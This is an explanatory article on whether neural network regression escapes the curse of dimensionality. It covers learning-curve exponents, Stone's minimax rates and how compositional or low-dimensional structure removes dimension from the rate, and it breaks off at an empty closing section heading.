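# The curse of dimensionality in neural network regression, and whether overparameterisation escapes it

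## What is the curse of dimensionality in regression?

The curse of dimensionality is the steep growth in the data or computation needed to solve a problem as its number of variables rises. In regression, the task of predicting a number from a list of inputs, the error falls as training examples accumulate, but with many inputs it can fall so slowly that no realistic amount of data reduces it very far. Neural networks used for regression often predict well from thousands of inputs, which raises the question of whether they avoid the curse. Many of them also have more adjustable weights than training examples, and one suggestion is that this surplus, or the way training handles it, is what allows them to avoid it.

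The phrase comes from Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, a technique for solving long decision problems one stage at a time. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, finds it in the preface to a 1956 technical report, where Bellman warned that problems with many variables are "quite definitely not routine" to solve. Bellman was concerned with computation, but mathematicians have since widened the term. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Curse of dimension* applies it to any problem where the work required by the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with dimension. Proving this requires a lower bound that holds for all algorithms. The entry lists numerical integration and function approximation as examples, but not convex optimisation, so having many variables is not enough to make a problem subject to the curse.

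### The regression problem

A regression method receives n training examples. Each one pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label y. The standard model, which *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) adopts along with most of the theory, is

y = f(x) + ε

where f is the unknown target function and ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The method returns an estimate of f, written f̂ here. Squared loss scores a prediction by (f̂(x) − y)². Its average over the training examples is the training error, and its average over fresh examples from the same source is the test error.

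Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, define excess risk as the gap between a method's test error and the lowest test error that any function attains. With squared loss this gap has a simple form. On a fresh example,

average of (f̂(x) − y)² = average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² + σ²

because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of both x and f̂, so the cross term averages out. The first term on the right is the excess error, the mean squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The second is a floor. Even f itself has a test error of σ² against noisy labels.

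This split fails on the training set because f̂ depends on the noise in the training labels. Suppose σ = 1 and a method reproduces every training label exactly. Its training error is zero, but at each training input it differs from the true function by the noise in that label, so its mean squared distance from the true function at those inputs is about 1. The true function itself has a training error of about 1 and an excess error of zero. A low error against noisy labels can therefore accompany a bad estimate of f, so any report of "error" in a noisy experiment needs a note of whether it is measured against the labels or against f.

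### Why dimension hurts

Suppose a statistician knows only that f is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Each label is then informative about f only near its input, so learning f everywhere requires training inputs near every point where f might need to be predicted. A grid of spacing 0.1 takes 10 points on the interval from 0 to 1, 100 on the unit square, 10¹⁰ in ten dimensions, and 10²⁰ in twenty, a case that Bellman also considered.

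Conversely, if n points form a grid in d dimensions, the spacing is n^(−1/d). A million points in ten dimensions gives about four points along each axis, a spacing of 0.25. Doubling the data halves the spacing in one dimension but shrinks it by only 7% in ten. Random inputs do no better than a grid, since they leave some gaps larger than others. Noise increases the amount of data needed, because each neighbourhood must contain several labels to average out the errors.

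High-dimensional data also tends to lie near the boundary of its space, where a point has neighbours on one side only. Ellis calculates that, for points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, an inner cube must have 93% of the full side length to hold half of them. The other half lies in the thin shell around it.

This arithmetic depends on the assumption about f, not on the learning method. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, compares the number of examples needed under two assumptions. To learn an arbitrary Lipschitz function in two or more dimensions to within an excess risk of e, a method needs at least on the order of (1/e)^d examples. For a linear function, it needs about d/e². With e = 0.1 and d = 10, ignoring constants, that is ten billion examples for the Lipschitz function and a thousand for the linear one.

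### How to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots test error against sample size. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many training sets of each size, because the error from a single training set can be high or low by chance. They distinguish it from the training curve, which plots error against the number of training steps on a fixed data set, though many researchers call both learning curves. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, adds a third use, for error plotted against model size, data and computation together, and points out that calling a curve a "power law" means little without naming the quantity on the horizontal axis. Here that quantity is always the sample size, n.

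Suppose the excess error follows C·n^(−a), for some constant C and some positive a. Taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log C − a·log n

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The number a, the rate exponent, is its steepness. Multiplying the data by m multiplies the error by m^(−a), so halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data.

| Rate exponent a | Fall in error when the data doubles | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
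|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16% | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The bottom row is a realistic case. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, measured a slope of about 0.1 for one kind of network training with only five inputs. Novikov notes that, for smooth targets in general, the best exponent any method can guarantee shrinks towards zero as d grows.

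A curve can also be flat for reasons other than high dimension. If error is measured against noisy labels, the curve is C·n^(−a) + σ², which levels off at σ² for any d. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes three regions in a typical curve: a flat start where the model does little better than guessing, a straight stretch, and a plateau at the error that no amount of data removes. Only the straight stretch has the slope a. A line fitted through the bend into the plateau will be too shallow, so Viering and Loog advise fitting a formula that allows a non-zero final error.

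The exponent also leaves out C, which can matter more than a at any practical sample size. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 data sets in which the two curves crossed in 15, so the better method depended on how much data there was. Squaring an error doubles its exponent, so rates for squared and unsquared distance are not directly comparable. The power law is also an assumption. Some problems produce exponential curves, and Viering and Loog, after reviewing the evidence on deep networks up to 2021, call the power law no more than a good candidate.

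### The network and its training

Most of the sharpest theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network, which computes

f̂(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x − b₁) + … + v_Kφ(w_K·x − b_K) + β

Here φ(t) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which equals t when t is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the K terms is a neuron, whose input weights w and bias b define a flat boundary across the input space. The neuron contributes nothing on one side of the boundary. On the other side, its output increases linearly with distance from the boundary, scaled by the output weight v. The constant β shifts the whole function up or down. The sum is a surface made of flat pieces, and K, the width, limits the number of pieces.

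Gradient descent sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly moving them all a short way in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. Each step replaces the list of weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error, ∇L is its gradient, and the step size η scales the length of the move. Weight decay adds to L a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each step also pulls the weights towards zero.

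A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than training examples. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs each. Each neuron has ten input weights, a bias and an output weight, so together with β the network has 24,577 adjustable numbers, or about 48 per label. Such a network can usually interpolate, that is, fit every training label exactly, including the noise, but weight decay or early stopping can prevent this.

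With this much freedom, many settings of the weights fit the labels equally well but give different functions between the training points, so the training procedure determines which one is selected. Any bias in the procedure towards particular solutions that does not come from an explicit penalty is called implicit regularisation. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that overparameterisation makes the training error easy to minimise and that implicit regularisation then leads gradient methods to solutions that predict well. They support this working hypothesis with proofs in settings simpler than practical deep learning.

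### What would count as an escape

People use "escaping the curse" to mean two different things. The first is learning every function of a given smoothness at a rate that does not get worse as d grows. No method does this, because the minimax rate for the classical smoothness classes deteriorates with dimension. The minimax rate is the best worst-case rate that any method can reach over the whole class. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) recalls this result before turning to a narrower class. The limit applies to every procedure that turns n examples into a function, including a network of any width, however one trains it.

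The other achievement is adaptation. The target or the data may have a simpler structure than d coordinates suggest, and a method adapts if its error falls at a rate set by that structure, without the user having to specify it. For example, Bach's bound on the excess risk of his networks falls like n^(−1/(d+3)), up to a logarithm, when no structure is assumed. If the target depends on x only through s unknown directions, the bound falls like n^(−1/(s+3)), and d appears only in a multiplying factor of √d. For d = 20 and s = 2, ignoring the logarithm, halving the first bound takes about 8.4 million times as much data, compared with 32 times as much for the second.

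Recent positive results are of this adaptive kind. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) proves rates for deep networks that depend on how the target breaks down into simpler functions and on how many dimensions the data actually occupies. Novikov writes that deep networks "sidestep" the curse because of the compositional structure of the functions they approximate, which is fair as a statement about adaptation but would be false as a claim about all smooth functions.

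Adaptation alone is also fairly easy to achieve. Linear regression has an excellent rate on linear targets, yet nobody credits it with defeating the curse. Bach asks for a single method that adapts to many kinds of structure without the user saying which is present. His networks do this in theory, but he found no polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to train them and left open whether one exists. Liang and colleagues raise the related objection that nearly all earlier rate theorems concern the function that minimises some training objective, which may not be the function that gradient descent finds. A claim to have escaped the curse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the target functions, the distribution of the inputs and the training method.

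It also has to specify what happens to d as n grows. In the classical limit, d stays fixed while n increases, and this is the case that the slope of a learning curve describes. Other theorems let d increase with n, because many real data sets have far fewer examples than the fixed-d limit assumes. The two limits can behave very differently. A thousand points in seven dimensions and a million points in fourteen have the same grid spacing, about 0.37, so if d grows in proportion to log n, the spacing never shrinks as data is added. Fixed-d theorems don't automatically extend to growing d, because they usually leave constants that depend on d unstated.

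Kernel methods predict by weighing a new input's similarity to each training input. Bartlett and colleagues review whether these methods can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well as the sample size grows. The methods fail in one example where the input dimension stays fixed, but succeed in others where it increases suitably with the sample size.

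## How fast can any method learn a smooth function?

If we know only the target's smoothness, s, the best excess error any method can guarantee falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Charles Stone established this exponent in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980) and *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982). He measured unsquared distance, so the exponent in those papers is half as large, −s/(2s+d).

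In the formula, s = k + α, where k is a whole number and 0 < α ≤ 1. Nemirovski's 1998 lecture course, *Topics in Non-Parametric Statistics*, considers functions on the unit cube whose derivatives of order k change by at most L·(distance)^α between any two points. When s = 1, these are the Lipschitz functions. When s = 2, the gradient is Lipschitz, so L limits the curvature. Suppose also that the n inputs form an even grid in the cube and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

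### Averaging nearby labels

One way to estimate f at a point x is to average the labels in a small cube of width h around x. The cube has volume h^d, so it contains about n·h^d examples. The average has two sources of error. First, f varies inside the cube, which for a function with Lipschitz constant L contributes a bias of about L·h, or L²h² when squared. Second, the labels are noisy, and the mean of n·h^d independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/(n·h^d).

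A plain average wastes any smoothness beyond the first few derivatives, so for larger s Nemirovski fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels in the cube. By Taylor's theorem the bias is then of order L·h^s, and the fit inflates the variance only by a factor that depends on k and d. Leaving out such factors,

excess error ≤ L²h^(2s) + σ²/(n·h^d)

Widening the cube raises the first term and lowers the second. Up to a constant, the sum is smallest where the two are equal:

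L²h^(2s) = σ²/(n·h^d), which gives h = (σ²/(L²n))^(1/(2s+d))

Putting this h back into either term gives

excess error ≈ L²·(σ²/(L²n))^(2s/(2s+d))

and the power of n is Stone's exponent.

With a million examples, s = 2 and L = σ = 1, the best width in one dimension is about 0.06, the window contains 63,000 examples, and the error is about 0.00002. In ten dimensions the best width is 0.37, so the window covers more than a third of every axis but contains only 52 examples. The error is about 0.02, a thousand times larger.

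Stone's theorem also covers two harder tasks. Estimating a derivative of order m lowers the exponent for the unsquared error to (s−m)/(2s+d). Controlling the error at the worst point of a region, instead of on average, replaces n with n/log n. In Nemirovski's proof, the logarithm appears because the largest noise average among the many windows is about √(log n) times the typical size.

### Why no method does better

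Proving the other half of the theorem requires a set of functions that no method can tell apart using the data. To build this set, we divide the unit cube into M = h^(−d) cells of width h and place a smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. Squeezing a bump to width h multiplies its derivatives of order s by h^(−s), so the function stays in the class only if the bump's height is at most about L·h^s. Each pattern of up and down bumps gives a different function, so the set contains 2^M functions.

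Each cell contains about n·h^d examples, and their average noise has standard deviation σ/√(n·h^d). If the bump's height is no larger than this, the labels in the cell give only weak evidence about its direction. A method will therefore get a sizeable fraction of the directions wrong, and each mistake adds a squared error of about L²h^(2s) across the cell. Setting the height equal to the noise gives L·h^s = σ/√(n·h^d), the same equation that fixed the best window width, which is why the upper and lower bounds match.

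Turning this into a proof requires ruling out every way of combining evidence across cells. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Minimax Theory* do this in one dimension and state the result for d dimensions. The argument has four steps.

1. Some patterns differ in only a few cells, which makes the corresponding functions nearly equal. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma guarantees a list of at least 2^(M/8) patterns in which every two differ in at least M/8 cells. Any two functions on the list are then at least a constant times L·h^s apart.
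2. With Gaussian noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can separate two hypotheses, equals the summed squared difference between the two functions at the inputs, divided by 2σ². For any two functions on the list it is at most a constant times n·L²h^(2s)/σ².
3. Fano's inequality concerns a rule that has to name the true function from a list of N candidates. If no two candidates have a divergence above D, the rule's average probability of error is at least 1 − (D + log 2)/log N. When N is at least 16 and D is at most a quarter of log N, the rule fails at least half the time.
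4. An estimate closer to the truth than half the separation between candidates would identify the true function, since one could simply pick the nearest candidate. Fano's inequality rules this out, so for some function on the list the expected error is at least a constant times L·h^s.

Since log N is proportional to h^(−d), the condition in step 3 becomes n·L²h^(2s)/σ² ≤ c·h^(−d) for some constant c. The largest h that satisfies it is again proportional to (σ²/(L²n))^(1/(2s+d)), and the squared error is at least of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). *Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, Nonparametric regression* (Pickens and Shimizu, 2023) works through the simplest case, triangular bumps of slope L on an interval, where s = d = 1 and so the rate is n^(−2/3).

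*Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proves that the lower bound holds for any set of input points fixed in advance, so choosing them carefully does not help. The proof compares Gaussian distributions directly instead of using Fano's inequality.

### What a minimax bound rules out

The minimax risk is the infimum, over all estimators, of the worst-case expected error over the class. The proof of the lower bound assumes nothing about how an estimator turns examples into a function, so the bound holds for networks of any width and architecture. For this reason, Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, write that the only way to avoid the curse is to restrict the class of functions.

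Local polynomial fitting, which learns no features, reaches this rate. If a function is known only to be uniformly smooth, a network can improve on the rate by at most a constant factor. Larger improvements are possible when the function is smooth in most places and changes sharply in a few. *Why minimax is not that pessimistic* (Fraysse, 2009) reviews results for classes that limit only an average size of the derivatives. On these classes, methods whose output is a fixed weighted sum of the labels can converge strictly more slowly than the best nonlinear methods. In one dimension, with two derivatives bounded in average absolute size, the squared error falls with sample size *n* as *n*^(−0.75) for the weighted-sum methods and *n*^(−0.80) for the best nonlinear ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

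Because of the supremum, the guarantee concerns only the hardest function in the class, and many others are easy to learn. For example, a method that always returns zero learns the zero function perfectly from no data. A network that learns some particular smooth target at a fast rate therefore does not contradict Stone's theorem.

The lower bound alone does not show that any single target has a learning curve with slope 2s/(2s+d). A learning curve follows one target as n grows, but the bumps in the proof become narrower and lower with n, so a different function is hard at each sample size.

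Fraysse closes much of this gap for classical estimators. The paper works mainly with the white noise model, a continuous idealisation of regression, and with estimators that shrink the coefficients of a wavelet expansion. Each standard estimator of this kind converges with its worst-case exponent on almost every function in a smoothness class. "Almost every" needs a special definition because infinite-dimensional spaces have no equivalent of ordinary volume. A set of functions is negligible if some probability distribution with compact support gives probability zero to the set and to every shifted copy of it.

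This is good evidence that the slow rate is not an artefact of a few contrived functions, but weaker evidence about the functions people want to learn in practice. Almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable, in the same sense of "almost every", yet most functions that scientists try to learn are nothing like that. The result also does not cover neural networks, which are not shrinkage rules of this type.

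### Labels without noise

When σ = 0 there is nothing to average out, and the only obstacle is the grid spacing, n^(−1/d). A polynomial fitted to the nearest few points has an error of order (spacing)^s, so

excess error ≈ L²·n^(−2s/d)

No method improves on this exponent either. If we divide the cube into about 2n cells, at least n of them contain no example. We can then build two functions, one with an upward bump in every empty cell and the other with a downward bump in each. Both are zero at every training input, so they produce identical data. For at least one of them, any estimate's average error over the empty cells is at least the height of a bump. Each cell has width (2n)^(−1/d), so the squared height is of order n^(−2s/d). Kohler and Krzyżak (2012) study the noise-free problem with randomly drawn inputs, measuring average absolute error, in *Optimal global rates of convergence for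 interpolation problems with random design*.

Setting s = 2 gives the exponent 4/d, which often appears in discussions of neural scaling laws. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, derive it directly for ReLU networks trained to reproduce particle-physics calculations, where the labels have almost no noise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so suppose that it fits one linear piece around each training point. Each piece has a width r proportional to n^(−1/d). Within a piece, a good linear fit leaves an error of order r², because the lowest-order term it misses is quadratic. The squared error is then of order r⁴, or n^(−4/d).

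The argument works only if the target has bounded curvature, that is, s = 2. Bahl and colleagues state the assumption as Lipschitz continuity, which is too weak because a Lipschitz function can have a kink anywhere. The error within a piece is then of order r, and the exponent drops to 2/d.

Bahl and colleagues treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, where d is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. The exponent may be higher because the target may be simpler than a generic function of its class, or the network may fit some of the curvature around each point. This is compatible with the minimax theorem. On noise-free targets with s = 2, no method can guarantee an exponent above 4/d for the whole class, but a network may exceed it on a particular target. The lower bound assumes that training finds a good local linear fit. Bahl and colleagues also compare the prediction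 with trained networks.

### What each extra input costs

For s = 2, the noisy exponent is 4/(4+d) and the noise-free exponent is 4/d.

| Inputs d | Exponent with noise | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent without noise | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times | 4.00 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 0.44 | 4.8 times | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
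| 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times | 0.04 | 34 million times |

With 100 inputs, a statistician who has a million noisy examples would need about 67 trillion to halve the error.

Halving the error takes 2^(d/(2s)) times as much data without noise and 2^(1 + d/(2s)) times as much with it. Noise doubles this factor in any dimension, and every 2s additional inputs double it again. When s = 2, noise lowers the exponent of the convergence rate from 4 to 0.8 in one dimension, but only from 0.040 to 0.038 in a hundred dimensions, where almost all of the difficulty comes from the distance between examples.

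### Where noise bends the curve

Real labels usually have a little noise, so neither formula alone describes the whole learning curve. DeVore and colleagues prove a single rate that covers both. For squared error, with L = 1 and constants omitted, it is

excess error ≈ n^(−2s/d) + (σ²/n)^(2s/(2s+d))

as long as σ² is below n. Earlier theorems held σ fixed and left the constants to depend on it in an unspecified way. Setting σ to zero in them did not recover the noise-free rate.

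The two terms are equal when σ² = n^(−2s/d), or

n = σ^(−d/s)

At this sample size, the error from spacing has fallen to the variance of a single label. With fewer examples, each label is more accurate than a prediction from its neighbours, so averaging helps little. Label noise becomes the main source of error as examples are added beyond this point, and the curve follows the shallower slope.

For σ = 0.1, s = 2 and d = 10, the crossover is at 0.1^(−5), or about 100,000 examples, where each term is 0.01. Below the crossover the exponent is closer to 0.40, and well above it the exponent approaches 0.29. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 300 times as much data at the noise-free exponent (0.40) and about 3,000 times as much at the noisy one (0.29).

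The number of examples at which the crossover to the noisy regime occurs grows very quickly with dimension. With the same σ and s, it is about 300 in five dimensions and 10^50 in a hundred, so a data set with 100 input variables and modest noise would never reach the noisy regime. The crossover also depends on σ relative to the scale of the function. If σ = L, it occurs at n = 1 and there is no noise-free regime.

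The bend may be hard to see in an experiment. In the ten-dimensional example, if the error were exactly the sum above, the local slope would be 0.36 at a thousand examples and 0.33 at ten million. A straight line would fit the whole range well, but its slope would match neither theoretical exponent. Anyone comparing a measured slope with 2s/d or 2s/(2s+d) therefore needs to know the noise level, even when the curve looks straight. Similar crossovers also occur outside smoothness classes. *Generalization error rates in kernel regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses one for kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty that discourages complicated fits.

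### Smoothness that grows with dimension

Stone's exponent equals 1/(1 + d/(2s)), so it depends only on the ratio of d to s. If s grows in proportion to d, the exponent stays constant. With s = d/2, for example, it is 1/2 in every dimension.

Some apparently dimension-free results contain an assumption of this sort. Kohler and Langer discuss a theorem by Andrew Barron, which gives networks with one hidden layer a rate of n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, for any d. It requires the target's Fourier transform F, which gives the strength of each frequency ω, to have a finite first moment, meaning that the integral of |ω|·|F(ω)| over all frequencies is finite. Kohler and Langer point out that this basically requires the function to become smoother as d increases. The frequencies of size r form a sphere with area proportional to r^(d−1), so if the target's frequencies spread over all directions, |F|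 has to fall faster than r^(−(d+1)) for the integral to converge. Each additional input therefore requires faster decay, and so a smoother function. A target whose frequencies lie along a few directions can satisfy the condition without being so smooth, but then it has extra structure.

Whether smoothness can plausibly grow with dimension depends on the problem. Requiring fifty bounded derivatives in a hundred dimensions is a severe restriction, and the problem is still hard for the local method above. With s = d/2, the polynomial in each window has degree d/2 − 1. In ten dimensions that polynomial has 1,001 coefficients. In a hundred it has about 10^40, and each window needs at least that many examples to determine them. The exponent is 1/2 in both cases, so dimension slows learning only through the constant.

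### Constants that depend on dimension

Theorems that treat d as fixed can leave out constants that grow quickly with d, so a bound with a good rate in n may still be useless in high dimensions. For example, if a method's error is bounded by 2^d·n^(−1/2), the exponent of n does not depend on d, but when d = 100 the bound does not fall below 1 until n exceeds 2^200, or about 10^60.

Such factors occur in theorems about networks. Langer (2018), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network*, proves a rate for targets built from simpler functions of at most K inputs each, with K in the exponent instead of d. The theorem's network width includes a factor of 2^K, which is about a thousand for K = 10 and about 10^30 for K = 100. This factor is harmless if K is small, but it does not appear in the rate.

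Stone's rate has the same problem. The constants in Nemirovski's bounds depend on s and d, and his theorem applies only when n is large enough for each window to be at least k + 2 grid steps wide. For s = 2, this is three steps along every axis, or 3^d grid points, which comes to 59,049 in ten dimensions. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, this requirement and the formula for the best window width give a minimum sample size of about 5 × 10^21. The crossover formula, which omits constants, put the start of the noisy regime at 100,000. The larger number is a sufficient condition from one proof, and a more careful argument might reduce it a great deal. But as it stands, the theorem guarantees nothing about the slope of a ten-dimensional learning curve at any sample size an experiment could reach.

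## What structure removes the input dimension from the rate?

Stone's exponent contains d because the only assumption about the target is that it is smooth. The d drops out if we also assume either that the target is a composition of functions that each take only a few variables, or that the inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Under either assumption, most theorems about neural networks concern the least-squares estimate, which is the network in a chosen class with the lowest training error.

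### Targets composed of small pieces

The simplest structure that removes the input dimension from the rate is additivity, where the target is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) of functions of one input each. Braun, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of neural network regression estimates*, recount that Stone proved in 1985 that splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, then reach the one-dimensional rate n^(−2s/(2s+1)) for any number of inputs. In 1994 he extended the result to sums of functions of at most t inputs each, with the rate n^(−2s/(2s+t)).

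The theory of deep networks replaces sums with compositions. Kohler and Langer define their class from the bottom up. A function of level 0 returns one of the input coordinates. A function of level l + 1 has the form

g(f₁(x), …, f_t(x))

where g is a smooth function of t variables and f₁ to f_t are functions of level l. The pieces may differ in smoothness and in the number of variables they take. Up to a logarithmic factor, the excess error of the least-squares network falls like the slowest of the rates n^(−2s/(2s+t)) over all the pieces. Bauer and Kohler published a similar theorem in 2019 for targets that alternate sums and compositions, and Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved one for ReLU networks on a class almost as broad as Kohler and Langer's.

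A target with 100 inputs can be built entirely from functions of two variables. Fifty functions combine the inputs in pairs, 25 more combine the results in pairs, and so on, until a single number is left after seven levels and 99 functions. If s = 2 for every piece, each piece and the whole target have the exponent 4/(4+2), or 0.67. The table compares this target with others that have 100 inputs and pieces with s = 2.

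| Target | Variables per piece, t | Rate exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times |
| Tree of five-variable functions | 5 | 0.44 | 4.8 times |
| Tree of two-variable functions | 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Sum of one-variable functions | 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |

In the last row, the sum is itself a piece that takes all 100 variables, but it does not slow the rate because it has as many bounded derivatives as we like. Schmidt-Hieber assigns it a smoothness of 2d, which gives it an exponent of 4d/(4d+d), or 0.80. The same argument covers sums of products of one-variable functions, but the constant in the theorem then depends on a bound that contains a factor of 2^d.

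The rate can be read off the slowest piece only if every piece is at least Lipschitz. Suppose the estimate of an inner piece is wrong by δ. A Lipschitz outer function passes on at most a fixed multiple of δ, which leaves the exponent unchanged, but an outer function with s = 1/2 can turn δ into √δ. Schmidt-Hieber therefore multiplies the smoothness of each piece by min(s, 1) for every level above it, where s is the smoothness at that level. If all the pieces in the pairwise tree had s = 1/2, those at the bottom would have an effective smoothness of (1/2)⁷, or 1/128, and the exponent would be 0.008 instead of 0.33. Lipschitz pieces can also amplify errors, but this affects only the constant. If each level doubles the errors it receives, an error at the bottom of the tree is 64 times larger at the top, and its square about 4,000 times larger.

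The assumption would exclude almost nothing if the pieces did not have to be smooth. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables is a composition of sums and continuous functions of one variable, but those one-variable functions can be very rough even when the target is smooth. Whether real targets decompose into smooth pieces is an empirical question. Kohler and Langer point to technical systems that engineers assemble from modules, and Schmidt-Hieber calls a hidden hierarchy "conceivable" in many of the problems where networks do well. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither is based on measurement.

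Schmidt-Hieber also proves a matching lower bound, provided that no piece takes more variables than any earlier level supplies. No method can therefore guarantee a better exponent on this class than the least-squares network.

### Why depth helps

The proof of the upper bound balances two errors, much as the local average did. Let S be the number of non-zero weights in the network. Ignoring logarithms, a suitable network approximates a function of t variables to within about S^(−s/t), and estimating S weights from n noisy labels adds about S/n to the squared error. So

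excess error ≈ S^(−2s/t) + S/n

The two terms are equal when S = n^(t/(2s+t)), and either one is then n^(−2s/(2s+t)).

For an unstructured function of 100 variables, t = 100, and with s = 2, halving the approximation error takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many weights. For a two-variable function it takes only twice as many. To benefit, a network has to approximate the target one piece at a time, and depth makes this possible. Kohler and Langer illustrate the step with two one-neuron networks, f(x) = a·φ(b·x) and g(x) = c·φ(e·x). Their composition is

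f(g(x)) = a·φ(bc·φ(e·x))

which is again a network. The output weight of g and the input weight of f merge into the single weight bc. In general, the composed network is as deep as the two together and no wider than the wider of them. For the pairwise tree, 50 small networks sit side by side in the first few layers, 25 more in the next few, and so on. A network with one hidden layer has nowhere to store an intermediate value like g(x₁, x₂) for another function to act on.

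Depth also lets ReLU networks benefit from smoothness beyond s = 2. Other methods that fit piecewise linear functions typically gain nothing from it, because linear pieces cannot match higher derivatives. Schmidt-Hieber shows that a ReLU network whose depth grows like log n comes close to the minimax rate for any s, although its output is also piecewise linear.

### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

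The other route restricts the inputs rather than the target function. If a machine has three controls and 1,000 sensors record its state, each reading has 1,000 coordinates, but the readings all lie on a three-dimensional surface. A million readings spread evenly over that surface are about 0.01 apart, whereas a million points are far too few to cover a 1,000-dimensional cube.

The intrinsic dimension, written d* here, has two common definitions. One requires the inputs to lie on a manifold, a surface made of finitely many patches, each of which is a d*-dimensional cube after some limited stretching and bending. The other, the Minkowski dimension, does not need a smooth surface. It is d* if the number of boxes of side e needed to cover the inputs grows like e^(−d*) as e shrinks. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi,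 2019) uses the Minkowski dimension to prove that deep networks reach the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d*)), up to logarithms. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses manifolds, and Chen and colleagues caution that neither definition naturally implies the other. For the machine with three controls (d* = 3) and s = 2, the exponent is 4/7 ≈ 0.57, whereas Stone's formula with d = 1,000 gives 0.004.

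Methods simpler than neural networks, such as nearest-neighbour averaging, can make the same gain on low-dimensional inputs. In the local average of the previous section, a window of width h contained about n·h^d examples. If the inputs fill only d* dimensions, it contains about n·h^(d*), and for a Lipschitz target the same calculation gives a rate of n^(−2/(2+d*)). If held-out data can be used to choose h, the user doesn't need to know the shape of the surface or even that it exists.

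Measured data rarely lie exactly on a manifold, because sensors add error. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (Jiao et al., 2021) allows the inputs to lie near a manifold, and its constants grow only polynomially with d. *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (Han, Hu and Shen, 2023) obtains a polynomial constant for quantile regression and contrasts it with the exponential constants in earlier theorems. The difference matters because d can be in the thousands even when d* is small.

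### The value of not being told

Stone's splines reach the additive rate because the statistician assumes in advance that the target is additive. Older methods also exist for single-index models, f(x) = g(a·x), and for projection pursuit, where the target is a sum of such functions. Each method suits one form of target, and if the statistician picks the wrong form, more data will not remove the resulting error.

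To use a spline method for the pairwise tree, the user would need to know which inputs go together. There are about 3 × 10^78 ways to divide 100 inputs into pairs, and each determines only the bottom level of the tree. The least-squares network doesn't require this information, because one class of networks contains good approximations for every arrangement. The user chooses only the network's size. Kohler and Langer suggest fitting networks of several sizes to part of the data and comparing their errors on the rest.

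Not knowing the arrangement only slightly increases the amount of data needed. Choosing the best of N candidates typically adds an excess error of order σ²·log N/n. With 3 × 10^78 possible arrangements, log N is about 181, so the added error is of order 181σ²/n, which falls faster than the tree's n^(−2/3) rate. The computation is much harder, because nobody can fit 10^78 models one after another.

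Many flexible methods cannot adapt in this way. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d) for a one-variable function h. On this class, estimators that use a fixed selection of terms from a wavelet series, a sum of localised waves aligned with the coordinate axes, cannot converge faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The least-squares network achieves the one-dimensional rate, n^(−2s/(2s+1)). With a Lipschitz h and ten inputs, the exponents are 0.17 for wavelets and 0.67 for the network. This example is better evidence of an advantage specific to networks than any of the manifold results, because local averaging also adapts to manifolds but not to this structure.

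### The global minimiser and the trained network

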